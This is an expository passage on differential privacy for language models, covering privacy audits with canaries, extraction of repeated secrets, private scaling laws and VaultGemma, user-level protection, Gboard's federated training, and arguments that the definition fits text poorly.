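Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 canaries in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and used it to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Good canaries for text are hard to choose. A string of random tokens stands out, but a model fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, may be unable to learn it. An ordinary email is easy to learn but hard to distinguish from other emails. Mitchell and colleagues therefore had a language model write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely. These emails were odd but mostly grammatical, and with LoRA they gave stronger attacks than earlier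 canary designs. Because the emails contained nobody's data, the auditors could also read them and plant several copies to test how well repeated secrets were protected.

Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic data, which developers can publish when they don't want to release the fine-tuned model that wrote it. Earlier audits searched the synthetic text for phrases resembling a canary. Mitchell and colleagues instead trained a second model on all of the text and tested that model for the original canaries. This method detected influences too faint to see in any single sentence. Publishing only synthetic text still allowed strong membership inference and some reconstruction. Most of the experiments used no differential privacy, so they show how much leakage private training would have to prevent.

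*ContextLeak* (2025) audits systems that put private examples into a model's prompt. A privacy guarantee for training does not cover these examples. A coin toss decides whether one of them is replaced with a canary, a planted test example, and the auditor guesses the outcome from the model's answer. If the guesses are right only half the time, as expected by chance, the audit has found no leakage.

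In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) asked how often a secret has to appear before an attacker can extract it. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on text containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between one and fifty times. The attacker knew the words just before each secret.

When the models were trained further without differential privacy, ten copies of a secret in the training data were enough to extract 64% of the secrets from Llama 3.2 1B and 88% from Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 3 1B, almost none could be extracted at ten copies, but 62% could at fifty. Google had pretrained the fourth model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy, yet 46% of the secrets could be extracted from it at fifty copies, because private pretraining does not protect text added later without privacy.

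Clipping gradients without adding noise raised the number of copies of a secret in the training data at which some models leaked it, but didn't prevent the leaks. Llama leaked almost none of the secrets at ten copies but all of them at fifty. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts, and still none when they randomly sampled ten responses to each prompt.

That is encouraging, but the privacy guarantee did not ensure it. For fifty copies of one secret, group privacy gives an ε of 250, which is too large to usefully limit leakage. The accuracy figures also suggest caution.

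| Model | News topics, no privacy | News topics, ε = 5 | Inference, no privacy | Inference, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The private version of VaultGemma did no better than guessing on the inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has three possible answers. A model that has learned so little from its training data can hardly reproduce it. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 for every method to keep the comparison even, but that is very small for private training and probably made it look less accurate than it can be.

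They also found that a good membership attack was poor at predicting which secrets an attacker could extract. In a wider set of tests, one attack distinguished training examples from others with an AUC above 0.96 for several models. Its AUC for predicting which training secrets could be extracted was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Auditors concerned about extraction therefore need to test for it directly.

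### Why private models should be small and batches large

Fine-tuning adjusts a model already trained on the language. Pretraining a model from scratch under differential privacy is much harder, and it takes so much computing that a developer can't find good settings by trial and error. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out scaling laws for private pretraining. These are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training, using measurements from smaller runs.

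The central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. If the program clips gradients to length 1, the ratio is σ/B, where σ is the noise level and B the batch size. McKenna and colleagues assumed that the loss depends mainly on this ratio, the number of parameters and the number of steps. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing tokens, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 noise-batch ratios. They could then estimate the loss for any combination of the three, and separately calculate the ε each combination would give for a dataset of a given size.

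The number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per example × steps.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the batch size or the number of steps. Without privacy, developers use much of their compute to train larger models. This tradeoff changes with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradient for every parameter. Clipping limits a gradient's length to 1 regardless of the number of parameters, but the length of the noise grows with the square root of that number.

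Suppose a model has a billion parameters, σ is 0.614 and the batch has 518,000 examples, the settings that Google later used for VaultGemma. The noise-batch ratio is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying it by the square root of a billion, about 31,600, gives a noise vector of length 0.04. With a batch of 1,000 and the same σ, the length would be 19, many times longer than the gradient could be. A smaller batch needs a lower σ for the same ε, but the reduction is far less than 500-fold. The comparison is crude, since random noise partly cancels over many steps, but it shows why a private developer should use computing power to enlarge the batch before enlarging the model.

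McKenna and colleagues estimate that with 10²² operations, the best private model has around 100 million parameters, compared with around 10 billion without privacy. The next table gives their estimates for ε = 4, with just enough computing that more would make little difference. They treat each person as contributing one sequence of 512 tokens. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

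| People | Operations | Parameters | Batch size | Steps | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 101 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 17 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 880,000 | 110,000 | 3.4 |

More data helps a lot, because each person's contribution is easier to hide among more people. By the same estimates, 10 million people at ε = 64 give the same loss as 100 million people at ε = 4, so a developer who can collect ten times as much data can offer a far stronger guarantee without reducing quality. Raising only ε, the batch size or the amount of data soon stops reducing the noise-batch ratio, but raising two of them together keeps reducing it.

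These figures depend on a large assumption. McKenna and colleagues trained every model with batches of 1,024 and inferred the results for batches hundreds of times larger. When they tested the assumption on their smallest model, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same noise-batch ratio, and they could not fully explain why.

### VaultGemma

Google tested the scaling laws by training VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma*, the accompanying technical report, that they used the same training data as Gemma 2 27B, which consists of 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, computer code and scientific articles. They split the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens because shorter sequences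 need less computing, which leaves more for large batches.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| ε | at most 2 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise level σ | 0.614 |

Training processed 53 trillion tokens (the batch size times the number of steps times the sequence length), or about four passes through the data. That is 53,000 tokens for each parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual rule for training without privacy. The model was trained on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. The program chose the members of each batch at random, as the privacy calculation requires, and filled the empty places with blanks, which made up about 1% of the batch on average.

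The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence for the scaling laws, although the team had refined them first. A company would want to know that the laws predict loss this closely before paying for a larger run.

With ε = 2 and ignoring δ, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain sequence was in the training data can raise that estimate to at most 6.9%. The 13 trillion tokens fill about 13 billion sequences, so δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences. That is too large by Vadhan's rule, although the practical danger is small with Gaussian noise.

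The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
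| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The scores roughly support this, though GPT-2 did clearly better on HellaSwag. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training method, not from privacy. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which requires particular facts rather than general patterns. The noise added in private training makes it hard for a model to learn anything that only a few sequences contain.

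To test memorisation, Google took about a million passages from the training data, spread evenly across its sources, and gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each. The model did not reproduce the text that followed in any of them, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had reproduced some.

Finding no memorised sequences in a sample of a million is consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a million, which would be nearly 40,000 memorised sequences out of 13 billion. More importantly, most passages in a sample like this probably occur only once or a few times in the data, and models rarely memorise such passages even when trained without differential privacy. The test therefore provides little evidence about memorisation of text that appears on hundreds of websites.

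Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

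Google has not said whether VaultGemma's training data included the Pile, so Diwan and colleagues can't be sure that the model saw each passage. But the model completed a SHA-1 hash, a string of random-looking characters, which it could not have done by guessing. This result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time and treats repeated copies as separate units. However, Google's finding of "no detectable memorisation" applies only to the sample it tested, not to the model as a whole.

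Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is". Two answers contained details of a real person that the researchers could confirm online. This is weaker evidence, because a model that combines common names with well-known employers will sometimes be right by chance.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have released a larger or better language model than VaultGemma that was pretrained entirely with differential privacy. In June 2026, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues still presented VaultGemma as the proof that private training works at production scale in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, and in November Noor and colleagues chose VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model. McKenna and colleagues had estimated that a private model with a billion parameters would ideally need data from a billion people at an ε of about 10, so both data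 and money limit the training of larger models.

### Protecting a whole user

Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better than protecting each sequence when a developer knows who wrote what. Web pages rarely come with that information, but emails, chat messages and forum posts do.

A user with many examples can change a batch's gradient much more than one example can, so protecting users requires more noise. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, compare two ways to protect users. Both first cap the number of examples from each user. Example-level sampling then fills each batch with random examples, as ordinary DP-SGD does, and adds enough noise to protect everything from one user. User-level sampling picks random users and takes all their remaining examples, so it can clip each user's total contribution.

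Example-level sampling used to require very large amounts of noise. Developers calculated ε for one example and applied group privacy, under which the allowance δ grows exponentially with the size of the group. But if a user has 50 examples and each enters a batch with probability 0.001, the user has no examples in 95% of batches and more than two in only about one batch in 50,000. Ganesh and Charles's team proved that the privacy loss grows almost in proportion to the number of examples, which means developers can add far less noise.

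As with the cap on hospital visits, a low cap reduces the noise but throws data away. With example-level sampling, the researchers got good results by setting the cap at the median number of examples per user. With user-level sampling, they found a formula that predicts the total noise for each cap and chose the cap that minimized it.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on questions and answers from Stack Overflow and on news articles, where each publisher can count as a user. User-level sampling was better than example-level sampling in most cases, but on the news articles, example-level sampling did better when ε was small or computing power was limited. Both methods improved on the model before fine-tuning, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to use private data at all.

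### Keyboard models

Google has used user-level protection longest in Gboard, its Android keyboard, which uses small language models to correct typing and suggest the next word. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes federated learning, which Google introduced in 2017. Each phone keeps what its user types, computes an update to the model, and sends only the update to Google, which combines updates from thousands of phones. The updates can also reveal text, so Google added noise with DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random batches.

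That system depended on which phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi. In 2026 Google replaced it for some models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it. Only a trusted execution environment can decrypt the data. This is a sealed part of a server's processor that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log that lists the exact programs allowed to use the data. Outsiders can read those programs and confirm that they add the noise.

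Having all the data in advance lets Google plan the training schedule. With DP-FTRL, protecting a phone takes less noise if it contributes less often and at longer intervals. For an English model, Google had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round, so it could run about 1,800 rounds before using any phone again. Over 5,000 rounds, it used each phone at most three times. In the old system, a phone might contribute eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. The new schedule needed a noise level of 5.16, compared with the 9.54 that the old one would have needed for the same privacy loss.

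| Japanese model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time spent training or collecting | 38 days of training | 6 days of collecting, then training |

The old system also favoured phones that were often available, whereas the new one uses all the uploads about equally.

Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use, testing each on 3.5 million devices. People typed at about the same speed with both models and corrected the suggestions about as often. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Its privacy loss, expressed in ρ, the measure the Census Bureau used, was 0.215, down from 0.641.

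Daly and colleagues describe this as a privacy budget three times smaller, but ε falls by less. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7. An attacker who starts out 1% certain of a suspicion about a phone could in principle become 98% certain with the old model, but only 53% certain with the new one.

The models in the new system have at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models will probably need graphics processors inside the sealed environment and faster links between machines. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses. If the system hid that, Google could count the random choice of phones towards the privacy guarantee and report a lower ε for the same noise.

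Gboard users' text now leaves the phone, and its secrecy depends on the sealed environments of AMD and Intel processors. These environments have known weaknesses, and an attacker may, for example, learn something from the timing or pattern of a program's work. But users no longer have to trust Google about what happens on its servers, which outsiders had no way to check under the old system.

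## Why text fits the definition badly

A row in a hospital's table usually belongs to one patient and contains what that patient wants to hide. But many documents contain nothing that anyone wants to hide, and one person's secret can appear in dozens of documents that other people wrote. Some critics of private training for language models therefore call it too strict, because it limits what a model can learn from harmless text. Others call it too weak, because it limits the influence of only one piece of text at a time.

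### A fact that appears in one document

The complaint that differential privacy is too strict for text rests on two premises. The first is that DP-SGD limits the influence of every unit, because its clipping and noise don't depend on whether the text is sensitive. The second is that much useful knowledge appears in only a few documents, such as a side effect of a rarely prescribed drug or the fix for a bug in an old program. If both are true, private training keeps the model from learning much of that knowledge.

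Suppose the privacy guarantee applies to single documents, only one document names the architect of a small town's library, and a model trained without it would give the right name 0.1% of the time. At ε = 2, ignoring δ, adding the document can multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.39, so the model gives the right name at most 0.74% of the time. A better prompt can raise this limit only by as much as it would raise the chance for a model trained without the document.

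By the same calculation, a phone number is protected. A model trained without any document containing Ann's seven-digit number would produce it about once in ten million attempts.

| Documents that state it | Total ε | Architect: highest chance of a right answer | Phone number: highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% | 0.00007% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
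| 8 | 16 | over 99.99% | 89% |

The bound allows near-certainty about the architect only after four separate mentions. The phone number is harder to guess, so it stays protected through more mentions. But the figures would be the same if the number belonged to a poison helpline, whose number is meant to be public.

### Why a learner needs its rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that a model can perform substantially worse if it does without facts this rare. He treats data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. When group sizes have a long tail, many groups supply exactly one training example. Some of these groups are so rare that they will probably never appear again. Others each make up about 1/n of all data, where n is the number of training examples, and together they matter a great deal to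 the model's performance. A single example looks the same in both cases, so a learner that ignores such examples loses the useful ones too.

The theorem says that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average share of future data that a group will supply, given that it supplied one training example. Feldman calculates it for n = 50,000 training examples from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten possible labels, a learner that guesses on those examples gets nine-tenths of them wrong. That adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

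Differential privacy forces some of this guessing. If m labels are equally likely before the learner sees an example, the model can give that example's label with a probability of at most e^ε/m + δ. For ten labels and ε = 2, the limit is 74%, which reduces accuracy fairly little. For a thousand plausible names, as in the example of the library's architect, it is 0.74%. The definition therefore restricts accuracy much more on facts than on the ten-class image tests that researchers often use to measure private training.

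In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that an accurate learner may also have to store useless details. In one of their tasks, a simplified form of language modelling, each source has its own string of random bits. A training example names the source and gives the start of its string, which is cut off at a random point and may contain errors. The model must predict the next bit of a new extract. After seeing a source once, the learner can't know which bit it will have to predict later or which bits are errors, so it has to store nearly the whole example. In a related task, simple attacks on the trained models recovered over 97% of the bits in examples from sources seen only once.

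A differentially private model can contain only limited information about its training examples, so it cannot match the best accuracy on these tasks. The examples a successful learner has to memorise are also the most likely to be sensitive, because each is unique and includes its own peculiar details.

These proofs assume that groups are unrelated, which Gavin Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. For example, knowing about one drug helps a reader guess the side effects of another. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also finds it unclear how far the theorems extend to typical datasets. The theorems establish that the conflict exists, but measuring its size for actual text requires experiments.

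### What private models fail to learn

The most direct evidence comes from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data ended in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 covered AI products and related subjects, mostly too new for the model to know. They chose articles that mention each other's subjects, so that a differentially private model had a fair chance of learning about them. They then asked the model to write each article from its title, and a second model checked every claim against the original.

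| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, new science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave the model no measurable knowledge of the AI subjects, and the model made false claims about them rather than omitting details it hadn't learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's probability over more candidate tokens, which makes wrong names and dates more likely.

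Average loss, the usual measure of a model's quality, can fail to reflect this damage. On many science subjects, the model trained at ε = 16 predicted the article's text better than the non-private model, but on average it made more factual errors. The scaling laws for private training predict average loss, so a developer who relies on them alone may not notice how many facts the model has lost.

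Private pretraining does more harm. VaultGemma got 39.5% of its claims right on the science articles, compared with about 50% for Gemma models trained without differential privacy. GPT-2, which OpenAI released before any of those articles existed, got 39.1%. VaultGemma also scored poorly on general knowledge.

Ramesh and colleagues also invented facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, stating each fact between one and 60 times per pass. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 statements per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even after 900 statements. The theoretical bound is much looser, and at ε = 13 it would allow near-certainty from a single mention. But the experiment used only 580 statements of fact per pass, and private training works best with very large batches, so a large private model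 would probably need less repetition than these results suggest.

### Who bears the loss

Rare text often comes from people who are rare in the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, but their accuracy dropped much more on the African-American English tweets than a non-private model's did.

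They traced the cause with handwritten digits, after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos; at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% and 98%. A batch of 256 contained only two or three eights. Early in training, the eights' gradients were about four times as long as those of other digits, so clipping removed more of what the model could have learned from them, and the noise hid much of the rest. Clipping alone left accuracy on eights at 93%, so most of the damage came from combining clipping with noise.

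In the same study, a private language model trained on Reddit posts similarly tended to predict extremely popular words. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (Çano and Habernal, 2025) found that models tuned under stronger privacy produced texts at least 77% shorter, with at least 10% less variety in their word pairs.

Feldman's theory explains why small groups can lose more accuracy under differential privacy. He considers a dataset with 50,000 examples from one group of people and 10,000 from another, each containing 5,000 subgroups. With ten labels and an ε of about 1.8, privacy lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one.

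A group's size isn't the only factor in how much accuracy it loses. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for a rare class of images and 7 for common ones, but it found no consistent disadvantage for minorities in two tables of personal data. Lower accuracy for a group is also different from prejudice against it. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) finds that private training reduces stereotyping when it is measured by comparing the probabilities models give to sentences, but doesn't reliably reduce it in the text they write.

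### Repetition, more data and retrieval

Facts that many people need, such as the names of capital cities, appear on hundreds of web pages, and the bound stops mattering after a handful. Defenders of private training can point to this repetition, but it is a poor answer for patients with a rare disease. It is also a poor answer for private collections, such as hospital notes or company emails, where a developer has the most reason to use differential privacy.

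More data can reduce the need to memorise. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study a learner that must recognise members of a cluster, each described by d numbers. With n examples of the cluster, an accurate learner has to store roughly d/n bits of irrelevant detail about them, so having ten examples instead of one cuts the requirement by about nine-tenths. In another task, each extra example cuts the requirement to a quarter of its previous level.

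Extra data helps only if it concerns the same subjects, and a larger crawl of the web also brings in new ones. In Feldman's earlier calculation, raising the number of examples from 10,000 to 50,000 cuts the loss from privacy from 3.5 points to 1.5. If the number of small groups also grows fivefold, the loss is still 3.1 points.

The best reply is that a language model shouldn't store rare facts. It could learn grammar and reasoning from differentially private training and look up the architect in a searchable collection when asked. This works well for public documents, which nobody needs to hide. For confidential documents, the privacy problem moves to retrieval, which the training guarantee does not cover, and a differentially private retrieval system has to use some of its privacy budget on every question. Ramesh and colleagues leave such systems to future research. In any case, an answer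 that depends on one record cannot be both reliable and differentially private for that record. A hospital can let a doctor look up a patient's file because access rules entitle the doctor to see it, and those rules do not depend on ε.

### Secrets in more than one place

The complaint that the definition is too weak applies the earlier objection about contagious diseases to text. The same secret often appears in several units, so removing one of them would not have kept it secret.

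VaultGemma's training data are an example. Google drew more heavily on the better of its many sources, so a document could appear up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee of ε = 2 treats each copy as a separate unit. For seven copies of a short document, group privacy gives an ε of up to 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. The probability of Ann's phone number could rise from one in ten million to about 12%. The allowance δ grows from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or to about 10⁻⁴ by the looser formula. At thirteen copies δ exceeds one, so this calculation gives no guarantee.

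A direct calculation for DP-SGD would give a lower figure, as Ganesh and Charles found for users with many examples. But Diwan and colleagues showed the danger in practice by getting VaultGemma to complete some passages that occur at least five times in a public collection. Developers can delete exact copies before training, but finding every paraphrase is much harder.

Long documents can also repeat information across training sequences. One of VaultGemma's sequences holds roughly 750 words, so a 9,000-word psychiatric report fills about twelve. If each sequence gives the patient's name and diagnosis, the ε of 2 for each adds up to 24. If the name is in one sequence and the diagnosis only in the next, ε = 2 still applies to the connection between them, because blanking out either sequence would remove it. For short documents, *VaultGemma* describes packing several into one sequence, so posts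 by ten strangers may share a limit that would have been strict enough for one.

Making the person the unit solves part of the problem. In the Enron emails, according to *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024), the median sender accounts for two records and the most prolific for 5,049, so a guarantee for one email gives employees very different levels of protection. But an email can also contain private information about the people who receive it. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice writing to Bob that she hopes his recovery from surgery is going well. If the unit is everything a person has sent, this email belongs to Alice's unit, and the guarantee for Bob's unit doesn't cover what it reveals about his surgery.

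Ganesh and colleagues therefore assign each email to its sender and all its recipients. Their guarantee then covers changes to the text of every email that Bob sent or received, though it doesn't hide who wrote to whom. It also requires a limit on how many emails each person can contribute, so the developer has to discard more emails when many of them share participants. In their example, Bob is involved in four of five emails, and a limit of two per person means the developer can keep at most three. Finding the largest permissible set is computationally hard for big collections, and the practical method favours emails with few recipients, so the model learns less from group discussions.

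A person's private information can appear in messages they neither sent nor received. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) describes an Enron employee who emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. Withholding her own messages would not have protected it, because she had none in the collection. The paper also gives an example in which Alice tells Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her who will have custody of the children, and then mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave both of Bob's messages, and even deleting their whole conversation would leave the one to Charlie.

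### Context and audience

Hannah Brown and colleagues think a better choice of unit cannot solve this. They rely on contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A nurse may share a patient's test result with a surgeon but not with the patient's employer. Differential privacy does not consider who will read the output or what the writer expected.

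The number of people who know something is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of files on offshore companies, for over a year before they published anything. If a developer had trained a model on their emails with ε = 1 per journalist, the combined ε for a source's name that they all mentioned would have been 300, which is no protection. Yet the name was still as secret as on the first day. Public text causes a similar problem, because someone who posts a phone number on a software project's page hasn't agreed to have a chatbot repeat it elsewhere.

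Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train general models only on text meant for the public. A model could then learn from a user's private text on that user's own device. They accept that differential privacy is mathematically valid however the records are related, that it works well for data like one person's search history, and that training with it is better than training without it. But they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving".

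Dwork's relative promise partly addresses this, since differential privacy was never meant to hide what other people reveal about Alice. But that is little help to Alice, who wanted her divorce kept private and may not have known that Bob's messages were in the data.

A stronger reply is that contextual integrity doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine attempts to apply it to language models and found that eight had replaced its idea of privacy with a simpler one, such as avoiding leaks of sensitive data or obeying a particular law. Applying the theory properly also means asking whether existing norms are justified, and no training program can calculate the answer. People can remember a secret and choose when to share it, but an attacker with a copy of a model's parameters can get around any such restraint in the model.

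Brown and colleagues admit that their proposed remedy is also hard to carry out, because web pages rarely state their intended audience. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) combines both ideas, using contextual rules to decide what information may flow and differential privacy to limit what anyone can infer, but it first has to turn the text into a database.

### How one rule can fail in both directions

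Under differential privacy, the limit on what a model can learn about something rises with the number of units that mention it, regardless of what they say. This works well for a table with one row per person, because facts about one patient appear once and facts about medicine appear in thousands of rows. It fits text badly because a useful fact may appear in only a few units and a secret may appear in many.

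Unusual examples may have both lower accuracy and weaker privacy protection. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each training example, which is smaller when the example's gradients are short. The groups that a model classified least accurately generally also had the weakest protection. In one set of photographs, cats were the hardest class to identify, and their average ε was 44% higher than that of cars, the easiest.

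Changing ε cannot fix both problems. To hold seven copies of a secret to a combined ε of 2, a developer would have to train with an ε of about 0.29 for each copy. Training on a fact that appears in one document could then raise the model's chance of answering correctly from 0.1% to at most 0.13%. Raising that chance to 50% would require an ε of at least 6.2, and seven copies of a secret could then change the odds by a factor of about 8 × 10¹⁸.

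## Narrower and weaker guarantees for text

Since no single value of ε suits text, researchers have changed other parts of the definition. Some proposals protect only a company's own documents, or only certain words in them. Others let the parameters contain secrets but limit what the model writes.

### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

In the most common approach, a developer pretrains a model on public text without differential privacy, then fine-tunes it on confidential text with DP-SGD. The inequality must hold for neighbouring versions of the confidential text while the public text stays fixed, so the guarantee does not cover documents in the public text.

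The approach became popular because a pretrained model has already learned the language and has little left to learn from the confidential data. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) tested Facebook's RoBERTa. At ε = 6.7, the smaller version averaged 88.2% on four standard tests. With ε below 2, accuracy was 3.8 points lower than without privacy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 2.1 points lower on a test of sentiment. The survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) also describes the losses for several language models as modest. Noor and colleagues, who used small batches, lost far more accuracy at ε = 5.

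In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022; final version 2024), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling the result private, arguing that text anyone can read on the web may still be sensitive. Their example is Peter W., a real person who once included his phone number with technical documents in a report to the government. GPT-2 memorised the number. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹² and advertise the result as privacy-preserving. If Peter then typed "The phone number of Peter W. is:", the model would complete it correctly, and the company could truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the messages.

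Some people never chose to publish the text. GPT-2's training data included a log of an online chat about sensitive political topics, and the participants probably didn't know that anybody had recorded it. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that even if whoever posted the log is to blame, a model spreads such information further. They compare this to collecting a person's scattered details and posting them in one place, which does harm even if every detail was already public. They are right about the harm. The mathematical guarantee is still correct, but it covers only the second stage, so it is wrong to advertise the whole model as private.

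They also doubt that the usual tests measure private learning. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images on the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using CIFAR-10's training images, and therefore with ε = 0. Tests on text often have the same problem, because both the "public" and the "private" text come from the web, so high scores may be poor evidence of how well private training would work on hospital notes. Later experiments on chest X-rays were encouraging and came close to the best non-private results, but they did not include a model trained privately from scratch for comparison.

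A developer can avoid the first objection by pretraining privately too, as Google did with VaultGemma, but that model learned far fewer facts. A developer could also pretrain only on text whose authors agreed to it, but there is much less of that text. Google's current tools for customers provide the narrower guarantee. In their June 2026 talk, Sinha and colleagues define the aim as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction, which describes the guarantee accurately.

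### Protecting only the sensitive words

Most of an email is usually harmless even when one line is confidential, so Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, protect only the sensitive part. A policy function labels each token as sensitive or not, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in a sensitive part of the text. The training method, Selective-DPSGD, adds noise only where the computation uses sensitive tokens. The researchers designed it for recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time.

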